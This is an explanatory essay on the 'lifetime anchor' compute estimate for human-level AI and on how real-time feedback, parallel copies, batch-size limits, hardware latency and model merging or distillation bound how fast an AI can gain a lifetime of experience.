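# How far a lifetime of experience can be compressed: real-time limits on AI that learns by interacting with the world

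## What is the lifetime anchor, and what does it say about time?

The lifetime anchor is a hypothesis from AI forecasting about how much computation, counted in arithmetic operations, it would take to train a machine with human-level abilities. A person reaches full adult competence after about three decades of brain activity, so a machine might get there with roughly as much computation as a brain does in that time. Forecasters use the resulting figure to estimate when developers could afford such a training run.

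The lifetime anchor is an amount of computation, and it doesn't specify how long that computation takes. Growing up takes decades partly because neurons are slow and partly because events in the world take time. A gardener who wants to know whether an apple tree was worth planting has to wait for apples, and a brain that ran a thousand times faster wouldn't shorten the wait. Computers can remove much of the first delay. How much they can reduce the second depends heavily on the kind of learning, and this affects how soon AI systems could match people at work whose results come in slowly.

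### Thirty-two years of brain activity

The best-known version of the hypothesis comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate when developers could afford the computation for "transformative AI". Epoch AI, a research institute, defined the term in its 2022 guide to the draft as a model whose copies would together change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra pictured systems that could stand in for people across much of the economy or do the hardest parts of science, which is close to human-level AI but not quite the same.

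The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The totals are so large that people write them by their zeros: 1e24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Cotra put the brain's work at about 1e15 FLOP per second, and supposed that an intelligent person takes about 1e9 seconds, or 32 years, to go from infancy to peak productivity. The anchor is the product:

1e15 FLOP per second × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

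Even if a human lifetime is the right yardstick, Cotra expected engineers to do worse than nature by more than a factor of ten, so 1e24 would not be enough. One reason was how much data models need. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), which would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read, yet it was still much less useful than a person at nearly any job done in language. Newborns also start with much that evolution has built in, perhaps including some understanding of faces and solid objects. A machine would have to learn all that, or researchers would have to work out by trial and error how to build it in.

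Cotra also drew on a comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts. Machines tend to be 10 to 1,000 times worse than their biological equivalents in energy use while running, but 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in cost to make, and training a model looks more like making a machine than running one. The remaining reason is that the computation needed for training grows faster than the model. A network that does ten times as many operations per second usually has about ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and more parameters require more data. Making a model ten times larger therefore raises the computation needed to train it nearly a hundredfold.

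From this, Cotra "somewhat arbitrarily" chose a median of 1e27 FLOP, a thousand times the anchor. The distribution is wide, with a long tail towards higher values.

Cotra made a further correction, cutting off all the probability below 1e23 FLOP and discounting the range from there to 1e27 on a sliding scale. This removed about 30% of the hypothesis's probability and moved the median to about 1e28. The reason for the correction was that training runs in this range were already affordable. The largest run of 2019 trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft. It used about 1e23 FLOP, a tenth of the raw anchor, and Cotra put its cost at about a million dollars. If the hypothesis were right, there was a substantial chance that a run no bigger than AlphaStar's could have produced transformative AI, and a large chance that one costing between $30 million and $1 billion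 could. Many companies had that much money, but none had produced transformative AI.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor 5% of the weight in the overall forecast. The largest weight, 30%, went to a roughly brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting between minutes and days. Cotra saw two ways the lifetime figure could still prove right, though both looked unlikely in 2020. A model much smaller than the brain might suffice if it could learn from tasks that give feedback within seconds. Or researchers might find a way to make a large model learn about as efficiently as a baby does.

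The objection from AlphaStar seems the weaker of the two, because it holds only if a company with a billion dollars in 2019 would have known what to train. The objection from data is harder to answer, because it is based on how much data existing systems had needed. It also matters more for the question of time, since a learner that needs a hundred lifetimes of experience has to go through all of them.

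### Current models are far past the figure

Google's language model PaLM had passed the raw anchor by 2022, with about 2.5e24 FLOP. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP, or 500 times the anchor. It also finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The Grok 4 figure is uncertain because it rests largely on public statements from xAI, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. In October 2026, the New York Times put a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at nearly 1e27 FLOP, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That is almost a thousand times the anchor and about equal to Cotra's first median.

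Not every leading model is that large. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less computation to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 1e26 FLOP to train, many of them far less; his statement appears in Chinese in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). So many of the best current systems were trained with less than a hundred times the computation of the lifetime anchor.

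That limit covers both stages of a modern training run. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In the second, reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error, guided by a score called the reward. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. McCandlish confirmed that the limit includes this stage, according to the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Another user in the thread, Vladimir Nesov, points out that the word "most" means the largest Claude models could have used more.

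Developers have gone far past 1e24 FLOP, and the simplest version of the hypothesis, that this much compute and the methods of the time would be enough, has failed. PaLM was trained with that much and did not set off an industrial revolution. The adjusted version is harder to judge, because Cotra's medians assume the algorithms of 2020. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, the report's main mistake was to expect algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they have in fact become about three times as efficient each year. Over six years, that rate multiplies the value of each operation by about 700, so 1e27 FLOP in 2026 would have been worth something like 7e29 in 2020, well above the median of 1e28. Even a run of 1e26 would exceed that median.

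The conversion is crude, since the measured gains come from the tasks that developers were working on, and a different task might have gained less. Still, the amount of computation that had a 50% chance of being enough under the hypothesis now seems to be available. If the result falls short of transformative AI, that counts against the hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because under the hypothesis there was also some chance that far more computation would be needed. If the result is transformative, that wouldn't support the lifetime anchor alone, since budgets of this size also had some probability of being enough under other hypotheses in the report.

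Two learners can also use the same total FLOP and differ enormously in how much they have experienced and in how much of that experience came from acting. GPT-3 used about 1e23 FLOP, a tenth of the anchor, to train on about a hundred lifetimes of text. That is around 1e12 FLOP for each second's worth of human reading, roughly a thousandth of what Cotra assumed the brain uses per second. GPT-3 was a smaller network than the brain and took in far more, but all of it was writing, and it had no chance to try anything and find out what happened.

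### From operations to years

The same amount of computation can take almost any length of time. At the brain's assumed rate of 1e15 FLOP per second, 1e24 FLOP takes 32 years. A cluster of chips that sustains 1e18 FLOP per second finishes in eleven and a half days, and one that sustains 1e20 finishes in under three hours. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which would be about 28,000 years on one chip or a little over 100 days on 100,000 chips working together.

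Developers choose the length of a training run for economic reasons. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It calculates that a run longer than roughly nine months isn't worthwhile, because chips and algorithms improve so fast that a developer who started later would do better. Nine months is far less than 32 years, so time would not be a constraint if the number of operations were all that mattered.

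Subjective time measures experience separately from the clock, as the time a human would need to take in the same experience. People read three or four words a second, so a language model goes through one subjective second for every three or four words it processes. A single running copy that reads 3,000 to 4,000 words a second goes through 1,000 subjective seconds in each second of wall-clock time, the time that passes in the world. The ratio of subjective time to wall-clock time is the copy's speed-up, here 1,000.

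A system can read at that rate because the text already exists, but a system that learns by acting has to wait for the results of its actions. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the system's policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that picks its next action, according to how the actions turn out. The feedback delay is the time between an action and the result the learner needs. For a move in a computer game, the delay can be a tiny fraction of a second, and faster chips shorten it further, but they can't shorten the delay of several years after planting an apple tree.

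Cotra noticed this difficulty in a footnote about a different hypothesis. In one of the report's scenarios, a model lives through episodes of several subjective years before it learns whether it did well or badly (a long "effective horizon length", in the report's terms). Such training would probably take too long if it ran in real time with a lot of human interaction. Cotra concluded that the model would have to run faster than real time and get only a tiny proportion of its data from interacting with people. According to a companion footnote, a network running at human pace would need to process its input between once every ten seconds and ten times a second, while this scenario requires thousands of times a second. Elsewhere, Cotra imagines a model working on a theorem or a novel for a few subjective years, which might take a few hours of real time, before a person looks at the result.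 At one subjective year per hour, the model would be running nearly 9,000 times faster than real time.

Cotra gave no such warning about the lifetime anchor, but it applies there too if the 32 years of brain activity stand for 32 years of living among people and things. A person cannot keep up with a model running at 9,000 times normal speed, so any conversation between them has to run at the person's speed.

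Simple accounting shows how much this costs. Let L be the subjective length of the lifetime, f the share of it that has to pass in real time, and s the speed-up for everything else. The wall-clock time T is then

T = fL + (1 − f)L/s

Faster processing can shorten only the second term. The results for a lifetime of 30 years and a speed-up of 100 are as follows.

| Share in real time (f) | Real-time part | Sped-up part | Total (T) | Overall compression (L/T) |
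|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 years | 0.30 years (under 4 months) | 100 times |
| 1% | 0.30 years | 0.30 years | 0.60 years (about 7 months) | 50 times |
| 10% | 3 years | 0.27 years | 3.27 years | 9 times |
| 50% | 15 years | 0.15 years | 15.15 years | 2 times |

At a speed-up of 100, the total wait roughly doubles if 1% of the lifetime must run in real time. If 10% must, the real-time part makes up over nine tenths of the wait, and better hardware hardly helps. Raising the speed-up from 100 to 10,000 cuts the wait from under four months to about 26 hours for a lifetime with no real-time share, but only from 3.27 years to just over 3 for one with a 10% share. The overall compression can never exceed 1/f, where f is the real-time share, however large the speed-up s becomes. This is the same relation as Amdahl's law in computer engineering, which limits how much a program gains when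 only part of it can run faster.

The derivation of the anchor doesn't give a value for f, which depends on what the system is supposed to learn. It is close to zero for chess and much higher for running a farm or raising a child. Time spent acting counts towards f, and so does time spent waiting, unless the learner can do something useful while it waits. The formula treats the two parts as if one had to finish before the other began. If they overlapped perfectly, the 3.27 years would shrink to 3, so the simplification makes little difference for any sizeable f.

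The value of L matters much more. A human needs thirty years of experience, and the systems Cotra looked at needed far more. Suppose a learner requires a hundred lifetimes, as GPT-3 did for text, and 1% of that experience must still happen in real time. With the same speed-up of 100, T goes from seven months to 60 years. Poor sample efficiency, meaning little skill gained from a given amount of experience, only adds expense when the experience is cheap and fast, but it can add years when some of the experience has to happen in real time.

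All these calculations assume a single learner, but a trained model can run in as many copies as there are chips to hold it. In the 10% case, a hundred copies could in principle split the three years of real-time experience into about eleven days each, provided that one model can absorb what they all learn and no copy has to wait for another's results.

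## How much time do faster processing and parallel copies save?

Developers can shorten the wait by running a single copy faster, or by running many copies at once and training one model on their combined experience. Adding copies doesn't make anything happen sooner for any of them. If a hundred copies each play a game for an hour, they gather a hundred hours of play, but none of them sees what happens in the second hour.

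Running each copy faster and running more copies use the same machines, so increasing one can reduce the other. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, practised in games that ran at about half normal speed. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that slowing the games down let them run slightly more than twice as many at once, which produced more play overall. Each copy's speed-up was therefore about 0.5, and all the compression came from the number of copies.

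AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, used both faster processing and parallel copies. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report that it played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, at 40 milliseconds a move. With about 80 moves to a game, each game took around three seconds. Two people taking a minute over every move would need 80 minutes, so each game ran about 1,500 times faster than theirs. Playing 44 million games in nine hours at that speed would require about 4,300 games at once, which is consistent with the 5,000 chips that DeepMind assigned to playing. Multiplying the two factors gives a compression of about 6.5 million.

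### How many players teach one model

The three best-known game-playing systems of that period, AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, all used roughly the same arrangement:

1. A group of chips called the learner holds the master copy of the model and publishes its current parameters.
2. Other machines, called actors, load those parameters and play.
3. The actors send back records of what they saw, what they did and how it turned out.
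4. The learner takes a batch of these records and calculates, for each one, how to nudge every parameter so that good choices become more likely. This set of nudges is the gradient.
5. The learner averages the gradients over the batch and changes the parameters once. Then the cycle starts again.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the training of the final version of AlphaStar. For each agent in training, 16,000 matches ran at once, and the actors fetched new parameters every ten seconds.

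Actors can send data to the learner before a game ends, which saves a lot of time. A practice game of Dota 2 could last two hours, so a learner that waited for whole games played with its latest parameters could have updated only once every two hours. Early in the project, OpenAI's actors sent data only after a game ended. By then, some of the data was several hours old and the model had changed thousands of times, and Berner and colleagues found the resulting gradients "often useless or destructive". In the final design, the actors sent 34 seconds of play at a time, about once a minute, and the network learned to estimate how the rest of the game would go.

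Even then, the copies had to run a nearly current version of the model. Data only a few minutes out of date slowed learning significantly. Using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, so reusing old games couldn't make up for a shortage of new ones. Both results come from the early part of training, and later methods may work better with old data. But the results suggest a risk for tasks with slow feedback, where the model that took an action may be months out of date when the result arrives.

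### Years of play and days on the clock

The preliminary AlphaStar of January 2019 trained for 14 days, and each agent experienced up to 200 years of play, according to a DeepMind statement quoted by bit-tech. Google DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) introduced a stronger later version, which trained for 44 days. Its learner processed about 50,000 steps a second and used each step twice, so about 25,000 steps a second were new. Steps were 0.37 seconds of play apart on average, so the system produced roughly 9,250 seconds of play every second. That play was spread over 16,000 simultaneous matches, so each match ran at a little over half normal speed.

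OpenAI Five learned from about a million steps a second, each covering 0.133 seconds of play. That is about 360 years of play a day. Its batch size varied during the project, so the total in the table below is approximate.

| System | Training time | Experience | Years per day | Overall compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, preliminary | 14 days | up to 200 years per agent | 14 | 5,200 times |
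| AlphaStar, final | 44 days | about 1,100 years per agent | 25 | 9,000 times |
| OpenAI Five | 180 days | about 65,000 years | 360 | 130,000 times |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | about 6,700 years, at a minute a move | 18,000 | 6.5 million times |

The last column exaggerates the saving over a human learner, because people don't need 200 years to master StarCraft. If a professional needs ten years of practice, 14 days is a saving of about 260 times, and the remaining factor of 20 makes up for AlphaStar's poor sample efficiency. AlphaStar also got a head start by learning to imitate players from 971,000 recorded human games. In the final version, this alone put it above 84% of ranked players, and reinforcement learning then took it above 99.8%.

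OpenAI Five's 180 days of training were spread over ten months because of restarts and reversals. The team also kept changing the code and the game, and carried the trained model over each time. Once the design had settled, they trained a new agent from scratch in two months, using about a fifth of the computation. The new agent won more than 98% of its games against the original. So people spent most of the ten months working out what to train, and more parallel copies would not have shortened that work.

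### When more copies stop helping

A single example is a poor guide to how the model should change. A team can win a game despite a bad move, and a gradient from that game alone would reinforce the bad move along with the good ones. Averaging gradients over a batch of examples cancels much of this noise, and if the examples are independent, the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the batch size. But once the average is nearly exact, adding examples hardly changes it.

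McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, estimated that the largest batch worth using is approximately the gradient noise scale, which is the variance of the gradient across examples divided by the squared length of the true gradient. A batch of that size gets half the improvement per update that a perfectly measured gradient would allow.

Over a whole training run, this gives a trade-off between time and experience:

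(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

Here S is the number of update steps the learner takes to reach a given level of skill, and E is the number of examples it uses. Smin is the fewest steps that could suffice with unlimited examples, and Emin is the fewest examples that could suffice with unlimited steps. The critical batch size is Emin divided by Smin. With a batch k times that size, the learner needs (1 + 1/k) times Smin steps and (1 + k) times Emin examples.

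| Batch size, relative to critical | Steps, relative to minimum | Examples, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

With a batch ten times the critical size, the learner needs 1.1 times the minimum number of steps and 11 times the minimum number of examples, which satisfies the equation because 0.1 × 10 = 1. Compared with a batch of the critical size, it takes 45% fewer steps but 5.5 times as much experience. Making the batch ten times larger again cuts the steps by only 8% and takes about nine times as much experience.

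McCandlish and colleagues found critical sizes ranging from about 20 for a simple image task to more than 10 million for Dota 2, although the Dota 2 figure is a lower bound. They expected larger values for complex tasks and for tasks with rare or delayed rewards. The critical size typically grew at least tenfold during a training run.

This is encouraging for hard tasks, since they can use more copies. But a large critical size also means the task needs many examples for every step that can't be skipped. Ten million more moves in a video game require only more computation, whereas ten million more hours of robot work would require a very large number of robots. However many copies run in parallel, the learner still needs at least Smin steps, and how low Smin can go depends on which parts of learning have to wait for earlier ones.

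In OpenAI's test with Dota 2, making the batch eight times larger, from 123,000 to 983,000 steps of play, brought the agent to the same level of skill only about 2.5 times sooner. By that measure, the two-month run would have taken five months with the smaller batch. Under the equation, the 2.5-fold speedup implies a critical size of only about 270,000 at that stage of training, far below 10 million. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the test covered early training, when the critical size is lower. The team also didn't adjust the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) for each batch size. McCandlish and colleagues assume the best learning rate for every batch size, and even then they expect their measure to be right only to within a factor of about ten.

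### Measurements on language models

*Critical Batch Size Revisited (2025)* measured the limit during the training of two OLMo language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The limit was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off. When the smaller model trained with batches that grew along with the limit, it did slightly better than the original with 43% fewer updates.

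*Power Lines* (2025) finds that the limit also rises with the amount of training text, following a power law. In the version Zhang and colleagues measured in 2024, the critical batch is 17.75 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the total number of training tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses the same exponent with a constant of 22.91.

Under this law, ten times as much text allows a batch about three times as large, so the number of updates still grows by a factor of 3.4. A run on 10 trillion tokens would use batches of about 23 million tokens and make around 440,000 updates. Adding chips can therefore offset only part of the growth in data, and the rest adds updates that must run one after another.

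The constants depend on how the model learns. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested batches of up to 2 million tokens in runs of 10.4 billion tokens and found almost no loss of quality. Zhang's formula gives a batch-size limit of about 900,000 tokens for a run of that length. The two studies may define the limit slightly differently, but the comparison suggests that better training methods can allow more parallel work.

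In reinforcement learning for language models, each update typically uses several attempts at each of a set of problems. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested different batch sizes with eight attempts per problem. Up to a point, larger batches reduced the number of updates needed almost proportionally, but runs with 2,048 and 4,096 problems per update departed from this pattern. This suggests that returns began to diminish by about 16,000 attempts per update. *Two Clocks* (2026) finds that the critical batch, the size beyond which returns diminish, shrinks as the learning rate rises, so the threshold is not fixed by the task alone.

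Averaging over more copies reduces random errors, but it can't remove an error that all the copies share. Such an error can come from a critic, a second network that many systems use to estimate how well things are going before the final result is known. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) points out that a critic lowers the noise and so makes small batches more effective, but that an imperfect one can push updates in the wrong direction.

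### A lifetime in 140 days

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes used AlphaStar to estimate how long a training run the size of the lifetime anchor would take. Training AlphaStar took about 1e23 FLOP over 14 days. The lifetime-anchor run needs ten times as much computation, so at the same rate it would take 140 days. Fitting 30 subjective years into that time would require running about 80 times faster than real time.

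Byrnes stated that his estimate holds only if a learning algorithm like the brain's, which nobody had yet discovered, can spread its work over many chips at least as well as AlphaStar did. As a worst case, he also supposed that what separate copies learn could not be combined. One learner would then have to live through its 30 years in order, and the whole factor of 80 would have to come from running it faster. AlphaStar is no precedent for that speedup, because it got its experience from thousands of matches that each seem to have run more slowly than normal.

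The inputs may also come from different versions of AlphaStar. The 14 days belong to the preliminary version, but Byrnes pictured about 400 chips, close to the 384 that trained the final version over 44 days. If the 1e23 FLOP is also for the final version, the same calculation gives 440 days and a speed-up of 25.

At the average rate of Grok 4's training run, by contrast, 1e24 FLOP takes about five hours. That would speed up a single learner by a factor of more than 50,000, but one learner can't use all those chips at once.

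### Limits inside the machine

A neural network processes its input one layer at a time because each layer needs the previous layer's output. Each update also needs the parameters from the previous update. Splitting a network across many chips reduces the work each chip does per layer, but the chips then have to exchange results at every stage.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) report in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* that a single message between machines takes about a microsecond, and combining results from eight chips inside one machine takes about ten. On a single chip, they measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication, the basic operation in neural networks. A typical multiplication in the large language models of the time took 1 to 10 milliseconds, so these delays hardly mattered.

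They start to matter when developers divide the work very finely. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* works through a network with 120 layers, two multiplications per layer and a delay of 9 microseconds for each multiplication. An update requires one pass forward through the layers, to produce an output, and one pass back, to calculate the gradient. The shortest possible update therefore takes

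4 × 120 × 9 microseconds ≈ 4.3 milliseconds

At that rate, three months allow about 1.8 billion updates. With 4 million tokens in each batch and the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the largest run that could finish in time is about 2e31 FLOP. Adding chips would not raise this limit, called the "latency wall".

Efficiency starts to fall much earlier, at about 2e28 FLOP, because moving data begins to take longer than the arithmetic. Adding chips still helps beyond that point, but each one contributes less. The threshold is about 20 times the reported size of GPT-6 Astra's training run, so if training runs grow fivefold a year, they would reach it in about two years. Larger batches could delay the loss of efficiency until about 3e30 FLOP, if critical batch sizes grow as fast as Zhang and colleagues found. Faster links are a less promising remedy, because latency has improved more slowly since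 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware.

The lifetime anchor is 20 million times smaller than the latency wall, so a run of that size can be sped up a great deal if its experience can be split up and processed in parallel. A learner that must process its experience in order can be sped up much less. If it updates once per subjective second for the anchor's 1e9 seconds, and each update takes 4.3 milliseconds, the run takes 50 days. Its speed-up can't exceed about 230, however many chips it has.

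Acting could limit the speed-up further, because each action needs its own forward pass of about 2.2 milliseconds. At ten actions per subjective second, the fast end of what Cotra treated as human pace, these passes alone limit the speed-up to about 46, and the lifetime takes over eight months. A shallower network or chips with shorter delays would raise both limits. A single learner could therefore reach Byrnes's figure of 80 only under some of these assumptions, and could not reach 50,000 under any of them.

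### How long developers let a run last

Developers could also accept a longer wait, but beyond some length, a run that started later would do better. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates that length for a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline. If the computation a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year, the best length is 1/g years.

Improvements in chips alone gave a rate of 0.28, which made the best run length about 3.6 years. Adding better algorithms raised the rate to 0.82 and cut the best length to 1.2 years. If budgets also grow and the developer can't add new chips partway through, the best length falls to six and a half months.

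Epoch AI later applied the same reasoning with faster progress in algorithms and estimated a limit of about nine months. Based on the trend in run lengths, it expects frontier runs to reach that limit in about May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, so once runs stop getting longer, developers will need to add chips faster to maintain that growth.

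This argument works because a developer who starts later can finish the same computation sooner. It is much weaker for a run that spends most of its time waiting for results from the world, because a competitor who starts a year later also finishes about a year later, unless their algorithm needs less experience.

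## Can what separate copies learn be combined and passed on?

In the discussion under his 2021 estimate, Byrnes asked readers to imagine ten identical copies of a model with roughly the mind of an eight-year-old. Each copy spends the next hour doing something different. One reads a book about trucks, another watches a television show about baking, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and so on. He asked whether engineers could then combine everything the copies learned into one model, and whether that model would be no worse than if it had done the ten things one after another.

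If what separate copies learn can be combined, ten copies can gain ten hours of experience in one hour, plus the time it takes to combine it. The worst case in Byrnes's estimate assumed that this can't be done. He attributed that view to an imaginary biologist, who holds that the way a brain learns during its lifetime isn't compatible with parallel experience.

One commenter thought the biologist was begging the question. Animals can't split into copies and merge again, so they couldn't pool their experience even if their learning algorithm allowed it. The fact that they don't is therefore no evidence either way. The commenter also argued that any learner whose experience is noisy gains from averaging over more of it. Someone entering a maze full of traps would want to watch as many other people as possible go through first. AlphaZero learned from thousands of simultaneous games, and no human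 who learned chess one game at a time plays as well.

Byrnes didn't believe the biologist either, and agreed that parallel experience must be useful. But he had no good sense of whether it might cut 30 serial years to 15, five, or two, because some things have to be learned in order (multiplication before advanced algebra, for instance). Developers have since built several ways to combine what separate copies learn. Their results give a fair idea of how much learning is kept when it is combined, but much less idea of how the outcome compares with learning in series.

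### Pooling experience and merging weights

The most direct method, used by AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, is for every copy to send its experience to one central learner. This leaves no separate learning to merge, but no copy gets to specialise.

Lessons in different subjects can also call for conflicting changes to the model. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), on a language model small enough to run on a personal device, warns that reinforcement learning on several subjects at once has to reconcile updates that may conflict. Training on one subject after another avoids this, but the result may depend on the order. Learning in series, the standard Byrnes set for his ten copies, therefore has drawbacks too.

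Developers can instead let the copies go their own way and combine their parameters (also called weights) afterwards. The simplest version averages each parameter across all the copies. Another, Task Arithmetic, adds up the changes that each specialist made to a common starting model:

merged model = starting model + λ × (sum of each specialist's changes)

Here λ scales the changes down, since adding them all at full strength could overshoot. A third method, TIES, keeps only the largest changes and resolves conflicts where two specialists moved the same parameter in opposite directions.

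Merging needs no further training, so it takes almost no time. But the copies must have the same architecture, and preferably the same starting point, and merging can lose most of what they learned. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a "see-saw effect", in which improving a model in one field makes it worse in another. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss from merging six specialists trained from one model. Averaging kept 24% of the specialists' average gain over the starting model, Task Arithmetic 37% and TIES 42%.

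To see why, they moved the starting model's parameters gradually towards those of each specialist. The model got better at understanding business questions early on, but its general reasoning hardly improved, and sometimes got worse, until its parameters had almost reached the specialist's. Averaging the starting model with the six specialists gives each specialist only a seventh of the weight, so the averaged model kept 74% of the gain in business understanding but reasoned worse than the starting model.

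### Matching outputs

Distillation transfers behaviour and leaves the parameters to sort themselves out. Developers train one model, the student, to produce the same outputs as another, the teacher. At each point in a text, a language model's output is a list of probabilities for the next token. In the basic form of distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to make those answers more probable, by minimising

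loss = −(sum over tokens of log p(token))

where p is the probability the student gave to the token that the teacher wrote next. The less likely the student thought it, the larger the correction. If the teacher's full list of probabilities is available, the student can learn to match that too, including the runners-up.

This method has a flaw, which *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls a train-test mismatch. During training the student always continues text written by the teacher, but in use it has to continue its own. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it has to continue from a situation it never trained on, and it makes more mistakes. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. Reinforcement learning has the opposite problem.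 The beginner plays their own games but is told only the result at the end, not which moves led to it.

On-policy distillation corrects the student on its own attempts:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the same answer and, at every token, calculates the probabilities it would have given to the next one.
3. A loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.
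4. Training changes the student's parameters to reduce the loss, and the student writes new answers.

The usual loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each position in the text it is

KL = sum over tokens v of p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v))

with p(v) as the student's probability for token v and q(v) as the teacher's. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The student gives them 80% and 20%, and the teacher 20% and 80%. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.8 × log 4 − 0.2 × log 4, or about 0.83. It falls to zero when the two models agree.

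A version that needs less computation calculates log p − log q only for the token the student chose. In the example this gives 1.39 or −1.39, depending on the choice, and still averages 0.83. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this version as the most common in earlier work. But when Liang and colleagues used it instead of a loss covering the teacher's 32 most probable tokens, they kept 19 percentage points less of the specialists' gain.

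Thinking Machines, an AI company, compared the time needed to discover a skill with the time needed to pass it on. Its researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with reinforcement learning for 70 updates, then distilled the trained model back into the original. The student matched the trained model in fewer than ten updates, with 50 to 100 times less computation overall. The researchers explain that most of the work in reinforcement learning is searching for a strategy, which the student can skip. The student also gets a correction at every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one score for the whole attempt.

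Alibaba's Qwen3 team had found a similar saving. Their starting model scored 55% on a mathematics contest. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. This comparison overstates distillation's advantage because it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model.

The teacher can correct an attempt before the student finishes it, which may be the most useful property for saving time. A teacher that has already waited for the results of many long tasks can immediately give advice on the first steps of the next one. Its successors then don't have to repeat the wait, as long as the teacher's judgement still holds for their attempts.

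### Six specialists in one model

The experiment by Liang and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, is the closest of these to Byrnes's ten copies. They separately trained six specialists from the same 35-billion-parameter model, one each for following instructions, interpreting images and video, using software tools for business tasks, understanding business questions, general reasoning, and reasoning about a particular field. Each specialist had its own supervised training, followed by reinforcement learning.

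To combine the specialists, the researchers first averaged all their parameters. The averaged model performed poorly, but its outputs were closer to the specialists' outputs, which made their corrections easier to learn from. The researchers then trained it with 164 updates of on-policy distillation, sending each question to the relevant specialist and favouring questions that the specialist could answer and the starting model couldn't. A frozen copy of the averaged model acted as a seventh teacher, to stop the student drifting too far. Ten more updates repaired general reasoning, which had fallen behind.

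| Model | Average score | Share of the specialists' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.10 | 0% |
| Parameters averaged | 70.96 | 24% |
| TIES merging | 71.61 | 42% |
| Distillation on the specialists' own answers | 70.96 | 24% |
| Best earlier on-policy method | 72.95 | 80% |
| Full procedure | 73.57 | 97% |
| Six separate specialists | 73.67 | 100% |

Combining the specialists took 585 GPU hours on 32 chips, or about 18 hours of elapsed time. If each specialist had needed a month of training, training them in parallel and then combining them would have taken about a month and a day, compared with six months in series.

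The gain was small, averaging 3.6 points, and the company tested four of the six skills only on private benchmarks. A second experiment, with public models and tests, gives stronger evidence. Five specialists in medicine, law, finance, tool use and instruction following averaged 71.0, against 44.1 for their starting model, and the combined model reached 70.4. But nobody trained a single model on the same subjects one after another for comparison. The experiments show that one model can hold nearly everything the copies learned, but they leave open the other half of Byrnes's question, which is whether a single learner would have done better by using its first lesson to understand its second.

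How the learning is combined also matters a great deal. In one variant, the researchers averaged the loss over all tokens in a batch, so subjects with long answers dominated the training. The share of the gain that survived fell from 91% to 61% (both figures are from before the final repair). Removing the frozen copy did about as much damage. *Open-MOPD* (2026) also finds that differences in answer length, and in how far the student is from each teacher, unbalance this kind of training.

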